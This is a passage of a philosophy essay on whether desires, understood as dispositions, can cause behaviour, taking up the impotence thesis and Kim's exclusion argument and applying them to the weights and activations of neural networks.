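# Can a desire that is only a disposition cause behavior? Dispositions, their bases, and desires spread across a neural network

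## What does it mean to call a desire a disposition?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. The standard example is fragility, the tendency to break when struck. Solubility and elasticity are also dispositions, and so is cowardice, the tendency to run from danger. Many philosophers think desires are dispositions too. On their view, to want a cup of tea is, roughly, to be disposed to do things that lead to getting one.

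The view that desires are dispositions raises a problem about causation. People explain what someone did by citing what she wanted, and they usually assume that the wanting helped cause the action. But when a glass breaks, its molecular structure seems to explain the breaking completely, and it is hard to say what its fragility contributed. If desires are dispositions, it is just as hard to say what they contribute to action. The problem is unusually concrete in artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day chatbots, because their counterpart of the molecular structure is a large set of numbers that engineers can read and change.

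### The fragile glass

When a fragile glass is struck and breaks, the blow is the stimulus for its fragility and the breaking is the manifestation. A disposition need never manifest, so a glass that is never struck can still be fragile. A blow is also not enough by itself. Jennifer McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, counts background conditions such as temperature and gravity among the circumstances in which a manifestation occurs. She also notes that the manifestation can occur in something other than the thing that has the disposition. The anger that a provocative remark causes, for example, occurs in the listener.

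The basis of a glass's fragility is the type of bonding between its molecules. In McKitrick's description, a blow warps the glass and strains these bonds, and a few of them break, starting a chain reaction that shatters the glass. *Three Theses about Dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) gives a widely used definition of a basis as the property, or bundle of properties, that is enough to produce the manifestation once the stimulus is there, and is actually at work in producing it. Some dispositions only make their manifestation likely, and their basis has to be enough to fix the chance that it occurs.

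This definition allows a basis to be a disposition itself. Philosophers call a property categorical if it is not a disposition. Squareness is the usual example, since we can call a tile square without saying what it would do if something happened to it. Molecular bonding is less clear. McKitrick cites the philosopher David Armstrong's remark that to talk of bonding is again to talk of how bonded things are disposed to behave. Electric charge also looks dispositional, and physics has no deeper property to serve as its basis. So the contrast between a disposition and its basis is between being apt to break and having the property, whatever its nature, that produces the breaking, and the basis may be no more concrete than the disposition.

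The difference between a disposition and its basis is clearest when one disposition has several bases. A crystal wine glass and an eggshell are both fragile, but they differ in material and structure, so different properties make them crack. This is called multiple realization. It leads Friend and Kimpton-Nye, in *Dispositions and Powers* (2023), to sympathize with the idea that a disposition is a second-order property. On this view, to be fragile is to have some property or other that makes a thing break when struck. The wine glass and the eggshell have that in common, though they may share little else. One basis can also support two dispositions. McKitrick points out that in metals, the same basis underlies the capacity to conduct electricity and the capacity to conduct heat.

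### Why "would break if struck" does not define fragility

Hardly anyone now accepts without qualification that a thing is fragile if, and only if, it would break if struck. This conditional is meant to define fragility without mentioning any basis for it. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed definitions of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006).

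Suppose someone packs a wine glass carefully for the post. If the parcel is knocked, the glass will not break, so the conditional is false of it. Yet the glass still seems fragile, since its fragility is the reason for the careful packing. C. B. Martin gave a similar example using a live wire, which is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. He imagined a device attached to the wire that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it dead. Until then the wire is live, but it would not conduct if touched, so the disposition is again present while the conditional is false.

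The packing masks the glass's disposition to break. It leaves the glass's bonds unchanged but interrupts the process that would normally lead from blow to breakage. Martin's device instead removes the disposition just when the stimulus arrives, which makes the disposition "finkish". David Lewis proposed a repair that handles the wire. On his account, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept long enough after the stimulus, would join with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. The live wire passes this test because it has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them. The packed glass still fails the test because it keeps its structure throughout the blow and does not break.

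Some philosophers, among them Sungho Choi, keep the conditional and reject the intuition that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is instead disposed to break when struck without packing. But then two internally identical glasses could differ in whether they are disposed to break when struck merely because one of them is packed. Another option is to say that the glass would break if struck, other things being equal, but unless someone can specify which things, this is nearly a tautology. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the situations in which something strikes it. This explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, but nobody has a good way to measure the proportions.

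These puzzles are common with desire. A person can badly want to leave a dull party but stay all evening because she does not want to hurt the host. Her politeness masks her desire, as the packing masks fragility. Someone else may long to be asked to give a speech, then lose the longing as soon as the invitation comes. If desires are dispositions, other states of mind often mask them, so a failure to act is weak evidence that the desire was absent. Lauren Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undercut some assumptions behind standard objections to the dispositional view of desire.

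### Stalnaker's formulation, and its rivals

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's 1984 statement of the dispositional theory, on which someone who desires that P is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true "in a world in which one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true". The clause about beliefs accounts for people who are mistaken. A thirsty man who drinks cleaning fluid, thinking it is water, does not get what he wants, but he would have if his belief had been true. Stalnaker similarly defines believing that P as being disposed to act so as to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, in a world where P and one's other beliefs are true.

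The two definitions depend on each other, so no desire has its own pattern of behavior. Someone who wants tea goes to the kitchen if she believes the tea is there, and to the shop if she believes the tin is empty. The stimulus of a desire is therefore much more complex than a blow, because it includes the situation, the person's beliefs about it, and whatever else she wants.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held view of desires is that they are dispositions to act. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) discuss the broader idea that desire is essentially a state of being motivated. They call this idea the main dogma of the subject and observe that philosophers presuppose it far more often than they defend it in detail.

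The view that a desire is a disposition to act counts some dispositions that are not desires and leaves out some apparent desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she does not want to. A common refinement says that a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes likely to bring the thing about, which excludes mere tics. Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to this refinement. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and the belief itself disposes him to serve that way, though he badly wants not to double fault. The view also leaves out desires that no action could serve, such as the wish never to have been born. Defenders can reply that this is a wish and not a true desire, which may be right but sounds a little convenient. Stampe's case seems more serious, because it shows that a person can be disposed to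 do what he believes will bring about a result without desiring that result.

Dispositional theories also differ in which dispositions they count. The strictest count only behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory narrow if it leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a narrow theory may still include dispositions to think, such as dispositions to make plans or to notice things that bear on what one wants. They class Stalnaker's theory as narrow. Broad theories also count dispositions to feel. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, gives the example of wanting his daughter to do well in school. He is disposed to encourage her and not to interrupt her homework, to feel pleased at her successes and anxious when she slacks, and to reject plans that would have her drop out. On his view, having the desire is matching this profile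 closely enough, just as being an extravert is matching the profile of an extravert, and there is no further fact about whether he has the desire.

Whether a machine has desires depends partly on which kind of theory is correct. If feeling is essential to desire, a system without consciousness has at best a borderline desire. Otherwise, what matters is how the system is disposed to act and, on most narrow theories, to think.

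The main opposing view is that a desire is an inner representation with a certain role. On this view, to want tea is to have in one's head a representation of having tea that is poised to drive planning and action, as if it sat in a "desire box". *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, an earlier paper by Schwitzgebel, treats this as perhaps the dominant view of attitudes in general, and lists Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske among its holders. In Timothy Schroeder's variant, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning.

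Much of the disagreement is about creatures that behave as we do but work differently inside. Schwitzgebel holds that space aliens who matched our dispositions would have our desires, whatever their inner workings. His paper *Superficialism About Belief* makes the same claim about belief and explicitly denies that neural states and low-level architecture are part of what belief is. Moore's *Why Beliefs Are Not Dispositional Stereotypes* (2023) explains that dispositionalists identify belief with the pattern of dispositions, while representationalists identify it with the underlying feature that causes that pattern.

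The choice between representationalism and dispositionalism largely decides how hard it is to explain how desires cause behavior. If a desire is an inner item that sets behavior going, there is no special mystery about how it causes behavior. But the representationalist has to find a separate item for each desire, which Schwitzgebel thinks leads to absurdity. He jokes that nobody has exactly 4,628,414 desires, because desires can't be counted that way. Dispositionalists can ascribe as many desires as the pattern of behavior supports without needing a separate inner object for each, but they must then explain how a pattern, or a tendency to produce one, can cause anything.

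Someone may want her fridge to contain beer for years, mostly without thinking about it. This is a standing desire. Her craving for a beer at half past nine on Friday is an active desire, which philosophers usually call "occurrent". Schwitzgebel holds that both kinds are dispositions and that they differ in how long they last. While the craving lasts, she is disposed to go to the fridge and to be disappointed if it is empty, and these dispositions vanish once she has the beer. On his view, any feeling of craving is a sign of the desire or a surface effect of it.

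### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a large calculation built from small steps that are nearly all alike. Each step takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, and adds up the results. In a common version, the step then replaces a negative sum with zero. The place where a step happens is called a unit, and the result is that unit's activation.

A toy network has two input numbers and two units, A and B. A multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by −1, then adds the results. B does the same with −1 and 1. Each unit's activation is its sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. The output is twice A's activation plus B's. Given the inputs 2 and 1, A's sum is 6 − 1 = 5 and B's is −2 + 1 = −1, so their activations are 5 and 0 and the output is 10. Given 1 and 3, the activations are 0 and 2, and the output is 2. The six weights were the same in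 both calculations, but the activations differed and lasted only as long as each calculation.

A forward pass is one run from input to output. In a language model, the input is text, which a program cuts into short pieces and turns into lists of numbers. These go through many layers of units, with billions of weights and some operations more complex than those in the toy example. The output is a probability for every piece of text that might come next. The program draws one piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs another pass. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by small amounts over a huge number of examples until the outputs improve. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

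The glass carries over fairly directly:

| | Glass | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | a blow | the input |
| Manifestation | shattering | the output |
| Lasting part of the basis | the type of bonding | the weights, and the way the units connect |
| Passing states through which it works | strain, bonds giving way | activations |

A language model usually chooses its next piece of text at random, so its dispositions only make a manifestation likely. The weights determine the probabilities for a given input, which is what Prior, Pargetter and Jackson require of the basis of such a disposition. Masks and finks are also easy to construct for a language model. A filter that withholds certain outputs masks a disposition without changing the weights. A program that swapped in different weights whenever a particular request arrived would be a fink, altering the network as Martin's device alters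 the wire.

Multiple realization also has an exact counterpart in the toy network. If we double both weights leading into A and halve the weight leading out of it, half of the six weights change, but the output stays the same for every possible input. The two networks have the same disposition with different bases, just as a wine glass and an eggshell are both fragile but made of different materials.

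The distinction between standing and active desires also applies to models, up to a point. If a model has a standing desire, its lasting basis is presumably in the weights, and whether the desire is active on a given occasion depends on the activations during those forward passes. But an instruction in the input can also dispose a model to pursue something for the length of one conversation. That short-lived desire, if it deserves the name, rests partly on the text.

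### Desires without a place of their own

It is sometimes easy to locate an artificial system's goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss characters in a simulated town called Smallville, each of which consists of a language model and a file of sentences recording what the character has seen and what its goals are. One character's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character invited other residents and asked what activities they would like. The best candidate for this character's desire is the sentence in its file about planning the party, which someone could delete without changing the other sentences.

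A disposition that a network acquires in training generally has no such sentence behind it. If we add a second output to the toy network, equal to A's activation plus three times B's, inputs of 2 and 1 give outputs of 10 and 5. If we then change a single weight, the 3 that leads into A, to 1, A's activation falls to 1 and the outputs fall to 2 and 1. The weight affects both outputs, so no one could have changed it to alter the first without also altering the second. Similarly, a single structure in metals underlies the conduction of both heat and electricity.

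A desire is distributed if it has no separate component and rests on many weights that also serve other tasks. Suppose a model tends, across many kinds of conversation, to steer users toward shorter and simpler computer code. It recommends deleting code, praises brevity and plans its own programs the same way. It is debatable whether this amounts to wanting simple code, but suppose it does. The weights that support the tendency may also be needed for grammar, arithmetic and any other desires the model may have. Such a desire is compatible with dispositionalism, which does not require a separate inner object. A representationalist would have to find a representation in the activations or deny that the desire exists.

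Calling a model's desire for simple code a disposition does not show that the desire causes anything. Given the text and the weights, a person could in principle calculate every activation and the probability of every possible next word without including the desire at any step. The next word is then drawn at random, and the desire plays no part in that either. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson concluded that a glass's fragility does not cause it to break. Similarly, if the weights and activations already fix what the model will do, or at least the chances of it, there may be nothing left for the desire to cause.

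## Why might a disposition be unable to cause anything?

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson named their 1982 paper, *Three Theses about Dispositions*, after three claims. The causal thesis is that every disposition has a basis. The distinctness thesis is that no disposition is the same property as its basis. From these they derive the impotence thesis, that dispositions do not cause their manifestations. Applied to a glass that breaks when a stone hits it, the argument goes like this:

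1. The glass's fragility has a basis, the bonding between its molecules.
2. The fragility and the bonding are different properties.
3. Given the blow, the bonding is enough to cause the breaking, as far as the glass's own properties go.
4. If one property is enough to cause an effect, no other property also causes it, unless the effect has two full causes at once, as when two stones hit a window together.
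5. The bonding and the fragility are not two full causes of that sort.
6. So the fragility does not cause the breaking.

Line 4 is the exclusion principle. The 1982 paper states it briefly, remarking that, given the basis, "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do". McKitrick, who calls this the "No Work" argument, states the principle as a separate premise. The principle isn't specific to dispositions, so similar arguments appear elsewhere in philosophy. Jaegwon Kim, for instance, considered a red cape that provokes an animal. If the cape's color is the full cause of the animal's reaction, its provocativeness does not help cause that reaction.

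Line 3 is hard to dispute, because a basis is by definition enough to produce the manifestation once the stimulus is present. The line is compatible with the blow, gravity and much else also helping to break the glass. Some philosophers accept the first three lines and reject the exclusion principle. Others defend the impotence thesis differently, by appealing to the fact that "fragile" means little more than "apt to break". But the 1982 argument requires that fragility have a basis and be distinct from it.

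### Does every disposition need a basis?

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson first assume that determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature guarantee everything that happens. Suppose a stone hits a fragile glass. If the past and the laws guarantee that the glass will not break, the authors say, it was never fragile. If the past and the laws guarantee that it will break, something beforehand must have been enough to cause the breaking, so the fragility has a basis. The authors then extend the argument to worlds where some causes only make their effects likely.

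The wine glass in its parcel is a counterexample to the claim about glasses that survive. If it is packed well enough, the past and the laws guarantee that it will not break, yet it is still fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out a gap in the claim about glasses that do break. Even if something was enough to cause the breaking, it need not have been a property of the glass. It could have been a property of another object, or a long chain of events leading up to the blow.

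McKitrick doubts that determinism guarantees every event a cause. Determinism here is the view that sufficiently similar situations always turn out the same way. A world could be perfectly regular in this way even if some of its events had no cause. She also points out that the argument, if it worked, would show only that the glass has some property that helps to cause the breaking, and that property might be the fragility itself.

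This last possibility sounds odd for a glass but not for electric charge, which has no known deeper basis. If an electron's charge is just its disposition to repel some particles and attract others, it may be a bare disposition, meaning one with no basis other than itself. The argument for impotence would then fail at line 2 for charge.

David Armstrong argued in 1968 that bare dispositions are impossible. Suppose a rubber band has stretched whenever anyone pulled it, but nobody is pulling it now. Armstrong thought we could have no reason to believe it is still elastic unless its elasticity were necessarily connected to some lasting, non-dispositional property of the band. D. H. Mellor replied that this is just the general problem of induction. We also believe things keep their shapes while nobody is looking, and we need no such connection to justify that.

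So the causal thesis is probably not true of every possible disposition. This does little to show that desires can cause behavior, because a desire is not a good candidate for a bare disposition. A person's desires would have a basis in the brain, and a language model's would have one in its weights.

The point about causes outside the object does apply to models, however. If a model prefers short code only because of an instruction in its input, its weights alone are not enough to produce the preference. We can say that the basis includes the instruction, or that the preference belongs to the model and the instruction together. Either way, the preference is still not an extra item in the calculation, so the desire may still be unable to cause anything.

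### Two models with one inclination

The distinctness thesis matters more for desire. Suppose two language models, X and Y, have different weights but the same inclination to recommend short code. They recommend it in the same conversations and with the same probability. Suppose also that this inclination amounts to a desire for short code.

The desire is a different property from having X's weights, because Y has the desire but does not have X's weights. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue similarly that fragility cannot be identical to both a certain kind of molecular bonding and a certain crystalline structure, because the bonding and the structure would then be identical to each other, which they are not.

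The toy network and its rescaled version have different weights but exactly the same outputs, so no one can object that their inclinations differ slightly. Someone could make that objection about X and Y, because two real models would never match exactly.

McKitrick replies that someone who identifies a disposition with its basis in one case need not do so in every case. For example, fragility might be bare in one object and have a separate basis in another. This is a fair defense of bare dispositions, but it does not help with X and Y, because neither model's inclination is bare.

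Prior, Pargetter and Jackson have another argument for distinctness, which covers dispositions that happen to have only one basis. It uses Saul Kripke's idea of a rigid designator, an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because it would have picked out someone else if someone else had invented bifocals. If two rigid designators pick out the same thing, they do so in every possible situation, so a true identity statement between them is necessarily true.

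The argument starts from the premise that "fragility" and the scientific name of a kind of bonding are both rigid, meaning that each names the same property in every possible situation. Suppose every fragile thing in the world had that kind of bonding. Something else could still have been the basis of fragility, so a thing could have been fragile without the bonding. In that situation, fragility and the bonding would be different properties. Since both names are rigid, they are different properties in the actual world too.

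McKitrick thinks this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Even if the bonding might not have been the basis of fragility, it does not follow that something could have been fragile without the bonding, because the bonding might still have been present while another property caused the breaking. To conclude that something could be fragile without the bonding, we must already assume that fragility and the bonding are different properties. Her objection seems logically right, but it does little to weaken the argument for neural networks, because anyone can build the rescaled network and check that it lacks the original weights.

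The argument for impotence now applies to each model separately. When a user asks for help with a program, X's weights fix the probability that X will recommend deleting a function. X's desire for short code is a different property from having those weights, so by the exclusion principle the desire does not help to cause the recommendation. The same is true of Y, so the desire that the two models share does not help to cause the recommendations they both make.

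On the view Prior defended in her 1985 book *Dispositions*, the models share the second-order property of having some property that makes them recommend short code. This view makes the impotence thesis hard to avoid. Similarly, when a lamp lights a room, the fact that at least one lamp is on adds no light. Stephen Mumford and others object that the second-order account makes dispositions causally superfluous, which they seem not to be.

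### Naming the weights by what they do

Armstrong avoids the problem by holding that a disposition and its base are one property, which we can refer to in two ways. On his view, brittleness is by definition the property that makes things break in the relevant circumstances. Scientists discovered that a certain microstructure does this, so he concludes that brittleness is that microstructure. He compares this to the discovery that genes are sections of DNA. People first identified genes by their part in heredity, then found out what plays that part.

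Armstrong also argues that we often talk as if dispositions were identical to their bases, and that a world with one sort of property is simpler than a world with two. These arguments seem weaker, because ordinary talk is loose and a simpler theory is better only if it leaves out nothing real.

Armstrong calls the identity between brittleness and its basis contingent. On his view, another property might have made things break, and then brittleness would have been that property. So he treats "brittleness" much like "the inventor of bifocals", as a description that could have picked out something else. If he is right about the word, the argument from rigid designation fails, because it works only if "brittleness" is rigid. It is hard to settle whether he is right, but we do seem able to say that brittleness itself, and not just the word, could have had a different basis, which favors Prior,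 Pargetter and Jackson.

Armstrong's view would let desires cause things. X's desire for short code would be the property of having certain weights, and those weights help to cause X's recommendations. But Y's desire would be a different property. "Wants short code" would be true of both models just as "holds the record" can be true of a sprinter and a swimmer with no athletic achievement in common. If we said that X and Y both recommended a deletion because both wanted short code, we would be using one name for two unrelated causes.

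That may be acceptable if we only want each desire to cause something, but it is less satisfactory if we want to learn about desires in general. People who explain behavior by desire expect to learn something about one person's thirst from what they know about another's, without checking that the two people's neurons are arranged in the same way.

### What the two models might have in common

Perhaps X and Y share a property that is also a cause. One suggestion is that a disposition is the disjunction of its possible bases. Being fragile would then mean having a certain kind of bonding, or a certain crystalline structure, or some other basis. Wanting short code would mean having X's weights, or Y's weights, or any other set of weights that would give the same inclination.

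The disjunctive reply does not identify the desire with X's weights, since they are only one item on the list. McKitrick notes that the disjunction could still count as another basis alongside X's weights. But the exclusion principle would then rule it out as a cause, because X's weights are already enough to cause the behavior. So the reply needs a separate argument against the exclusion principle.

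Many philosophers also doubt that a disjunction could cause anything, even if no other property competed with it to be the cause. David Lewis said that a disposition is "too disjunctive and too extrinsic to occupy any causal role". Kim worries that a disjunction of very different properties need not support any scientific law. If some jade samples are one mineral and some are another, we learn little about jade in general by testing only the first mineral.

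McKitrick replies that a list can describe a perfectly natural property. Being a cat is the same as being a female cat or a male cat, and nobody thinks that makes it an artificial property. A better example is opiates, which differ in chemical structure but form a reasonable scientific kind because they all relieve pain by binding to the same receptors in the brain. McKitrick concedes that this does not work for every disposition. An animal might attack something because of its color, its smell or the way it moves, and it is hard to believe that "red or smelling of blood or oscillating" names a natural property. Her defense therefore covers only some dispositions, and she admits that we have no clear test for which ones.

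The toy network suggests that a desire for short code could be more like being an opiate or more like being provocative, depending on which models we compare. In the original network, the weights from the two inputs into A are 3 and −1, and the weight out of A is 2. In the rescaled network, they are 6, −2 and 1. The individual weights differ, but multiplying the weights along each route through A gives 6 and −2 in both networks. So the networks share a property that looks relevant to their outputs, and we missed it only because we looked at the weights one at a time.

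But we could also replace A with two copies of itself, each with the original weights leading in and a weight of 1 leading out. The outputs would again be the same, but there would be twice as many routes, and the products along them would be 3 and −1. We could find a more abstract description that covers all three networks. However, the more different networks it has to cover, the closer it comes to "whatever produces these outputs", which is how Prior describes the disposition itself.

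A related proposal is that the shared property belongs to the system as a whole. *The Material Mind* criticizes Armstrong for assuming, without argument, that the property that causes a disposition's manifestations must belong to the object's microscopic parts. The book holds that the distinction between dispositional and categorical applies to our descriptions, not to the properties themselves, and that a property of the whole object can cause the manifestation. On this view, desires and beliefs can help cause actions without being identical to any microscopic property of the brain.

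The book's example is color vision. People judge red and violet, at opposite ends of the rainbow, to be more alike than either is to green, so their judgments of similarity cannot come from a one-dimensional scale. In 1962 Roger Shepard showed that, leaving brightness aside, the judgments require at least two dimensions, with the colors arranged roughly in a circle. He could work this out from the judgments without knowing which neurons were responsible. According to the book, this structure describes a real property of the person, which explains the judgments whatever neurons it depends on.

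X and Y might likewise share some large-scale structure that researchers could discover and describe without listing weights. That would be a good reason to think the desire they share is more than a shared label. But it would not by itself answer the argument for impotence, because the exclusion principle would apply to the structure just as it applied to the desire. X's weights would still be enough to fix the probabilities, and the structure would still be a different property from having exactly those weights.

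### The desire in this model

Mumford makes a more modest claim than Armstrong. He agrees that brittleness in general is not the same property as any particular microstructure. But he thinks that each instance of brittleness, meaning a particular object's being brittle, is identical to an instance of some basis. On his view, this vase's brittleness is the same thing as its microstructure, and another vase's brittleness may be a quite different microstructure.

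If this works, multiple realization is no longer a problem. X's desire for short code is the same instance as X's having its weights, and Y's desire is the same instance as Y's having different weights. X's desire therefore causes whatever X's having its weights causes. The exclusion principle cannot rule out the desire, because it excludes only things that are distinct from the cause.

Prior anticipated a view like this in her 1985 book and complained that she could not see what an instance was supposed to be. If brittleness and the microstructure are different properties, how can having one be the same thing as having the other? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument from rigid designation may also apply to instances, since Kripke used his original version against the identity of individual mental and physical states. Mumford disagrees but, according to the encyclopedia,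 says little to support his position. Bradley Rives raised a further objection to Mumford in 2005. Rives also restated the argument for impotence so that it no longer assumes line 5, which denies that a disposition and its basis could both be full causes.

One answer to Prior is that instances are more basic than properties. Philosophers who take this approach call an instance a trope. The redness of one apple is a trope, and the redness of another apple is a second, similar trope. A property such as redness is just a class of tropes that resemble one another. A trope can belong to more than one class, so the same trope can be an instance of both fragility and a kind of bonding. McKitrick discusses a solution of this sort by Cynthia and Graham Macdonald. This approach makes clear what it means to say that X's desire is the same thing as X's having certain weights, but it requires a fairly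 large commitment about what properties are.

Even so, it can be hard to say which instance the disposition is. Suppose a drink contains both arsenic and cyanide, each in a deadly dose. The drink's deadliness cannot be identical both to its containing arsenic and to its containing cyanide, because those are different. If it is identical to the combination, then it does not cause the death of a drinker with a high tolerance for arsenic, since only the cyanide kills him. A defender of instance identity could reply that the drink has two deadly dispositions, one for each poison. But if we are willing to divide deadliness within one drink, we could have divided fragility between glasses and eggshells, and we would not have needed to appeal to instances.

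A network could contain the same kind of backup. Suppose two separate groups of weights each incline X toward short code, and some requests leave one group idle. X's desire cannot be identical to each of the two groups. We could instead identify it with X's entire set of weights, but X's ability to do arithmetic presumably also rests on its weights. If we identified that ability with the entire set too, the desire and the ability would be the same instance.

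Instance identity also raises a more general worry. *The Material Mind* uses the example of a red billiard ball setting a white one moving to show that we can distinguish the facts about a cause that are responsible for its effect from those that are not. The white ball moves because the red ball had a certain momentum, not because it was red. Similarly, if X's having its weights and X's desire for short code are the same thing, we can ask whether that thing causes X's recommendation because it is a desire, or only because it is an arrangement of weights that also happens to be a desire.

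The comparison with color is imperfect. We could paint the red ball blue without changing its momentum, but we could not remove X's inclination to recommend short code without changing its weights or something else about how it runs. This shows only that X must have the desire if it has those weights and runs that way. Something can unavoidably accompany a cause without contributing to the effect, as the ball's shadow accompanies the ball.

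A trope theorist might reject the question. On this view, the trope itself is the cause, and it has no separate weight and desire aspects, one of which must be the cause. It just belongs to two classes, desires and arrangements of weights. This seems to me only to move the difficulty, because we can still ask whether the trope's resemblance to other desires, or to other arrangements of weights, matters to what it causes. If only the resemblance to other arrangements of weights matters, then X's desire is a cause, but calling it a desire does not help explain what it did.

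### Properties that are both dispositions and qualities

C. B. Martin and John Heil hold that every property is both dispositional and qualitative, where "qualitative" means roughly "categorical". A ball's roundness, for example, is both a shape and a power to roll. Martin thought of these as "identical with one another and with the unitary intrinsic property itself", rather than as two parts of it. If they are right, line 2 of the argument is mistaken, because there is no purely categorical basis that could do the causing in place of the disposition.

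The usual objection, which Armstrong pressed, is that nobody has explained how a quality and a power can be the same thing. Being round does not seem to be the same as being disposed to roll, even if anything round must be disposed to roll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several recent attempts to explain how they could be the same, and says the view needs such an explanation before it can compete with its rivals.

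The view fits a network's weights rather well. A computer stores a weight as a physical pattern in its memory, and the pattern counts as a weight of 3 only because the machine uses it to multiply an incoming number by 3. A weight is therefore already a small, simple tendency, at least given the machine it is in, so it is misleading to think of the weights as inert structure and the desire as a mere tendency.

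But Martin and Heil attribute causal power to genuine properties, and it is doubtful that a desire for short code is one. Heil says that the word "fragile" applies to a range of similar properties rather than to a single property that all fragile things share. He could say the same about "wants short code", which would be true of X because of X's weights and true of Y because of Y's. The weights would themselves be powers, and they would cause the recommendations. This is close to Armstrong's conclusion, but Martin and Heil reach it without assuming that the weights are merely categorical.

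Each identity reply leaves a question open. If X's desire is identical to something about X's weights, it causes what they cause, but we still have to explain what it has in common with Y's desire and whether its being a desire made any difference to what it caused. If the desire is instead something X and Y share, it is distinct from X's weights, and whether it can cause anything depends on the exclusion principle.

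## If the basis is sufficient, can the desire also be a cause?

Kim used the exclusion principle to raise a problem about the mind in general, without assuming that desires are dispositions. His target was nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties are different from physical properties but supervene on them, meaning that two people cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. Nonreductive physicalists also hold that mental properties cause behavior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls Kim's problem the leading objection to their view.

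Ned Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, sets out Kim's argument using one mental state that seems to cause another. Suppose a woman's desire for tea causes her to decide to fill the kettle. The desire supervenes on a state of her brain, and the decision supervenes on a later state. Once she is in the later brain state, she has decided, whatever happened before. So Kim infers that her desire can cause the decision only by causing the later brain state. But the earlier brain state is enough to cause the later one. By the exclusion principle, the desire does not cause the later brain state, so it does not cause the decision.

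Kim's argument is the argument about fragility with a brain state in place of the molecular bonding, but the reason for thinking the basis is sufficient is different. The basis of a glass's fragility is by definition sufficient for the glass to break, given the blow. Kim assumes that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For a neural network, we can check whether the basis is sufficient by doing the calculation.

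Prior, Pargetter and Jackson accepted that dispositions are causally impotent. *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that Kim instead rejected nonreductive physicalism, because he thought mental states obviously cause physical events. On his view, model X's desire for short code could cause its recommendations only if the desire were nothing over and above something physical, and the identity replies show how hard it is to say what that physical thing would be.

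### Three tests of a cause

Whether a desire is causally efficacious depends on what it takes for a property to help produce an effect. The simplest test McKitrick considers is counterfactual dependence, on which a property is efficacious if the effect would not have occurred without it. Fragility passes this test, since the blow would not have broken the glass if the glass had not been fragile. X's desire also passes if X would not have recommended deleting the function had it lacked the desire.

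An example from Block's *Can the mind change the world?* (1990) suggests that this test is too easy to pass. A metal rod heats up and sets off a bomb. Because of the rod's composition, its electrical conductivity rises whenever its thermal conductivity does. So if its electrical conductivity had not risen, the bomb would not have gone off. But heat set off the bomb, so the rise in electrical conductivity seems only to have accompanied the cause. Someone who denies that desires are causes can say that X's desire accompanies its weights in the same way.

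Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, nevertheless treats counterfactual dependence as sufficient for causation. He admits that this implies some other higher-level causes that might seem problematic. His position is consistent, but it makes "the desire was a cause" a weaker claim than most people probably have in mind.

McKitrick finds a second test, minimal sufficiency, more promising. A set of properties is minimally sufficient for an effect if, given the laws of nature, the whole set guarantees the effect and no smaller part does. An efficacious property has to belong to such a set. This test also admits too many properties. Suppose a refrigerator is built so that if it hums, it cools. Its humming and its being built that way together guarantee that it cools, so the humming would count as helping to keep the food cold. McKitrick suggests admitting only natural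 properties. She also points out that an effect can have more than one minimally sufficient set. When a glass breaks, one set might contain the blow and the glass's bonding, and another the blow and the glass's fragility.

The third test is difference-making. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, a paper from 2009, give two conditions for one property to make a difference to another:

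1. In every relevantly similar situation where the first property is present, the second is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where the first is absent, the second is absent.

James Woodward's interventionism is a well-known theory of this kind. On his account, roughly, one factor causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is an outside change to the first factor that can affect the second only through the first.

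Difference-making can separate the rod's thermal conductivity from its electrical conductivity. Diamond conducts heat very well but hardly conducts electricity, so a diamond rod could also have set off the bomb. High electrical conductivity fails the second condition if we count the diamond rod as relevantly similar, but passes if we count only rods made of the original metal. So the result depends on which situations we compare, and this matters a great deal for desires.

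### Can an effect have two full causes?

McKitrick rejects the exclusion principle. Suppose the provocative cape from Kim's example is crimson and a bull charges at it. The cape is also red and colored, and its surface reflects light in a particular way. The exclusion principle implies that at most one of these properties provoked the bull, and McKitrick sees no good way to choose. She also imagines a crude scale that shows only whether a package weighs more than 20 pounds. If a 21-pound package tips the scale, she wants to say that its weighing 21 pounds and its weighing more than 20 pounds both caused the scale to tip.

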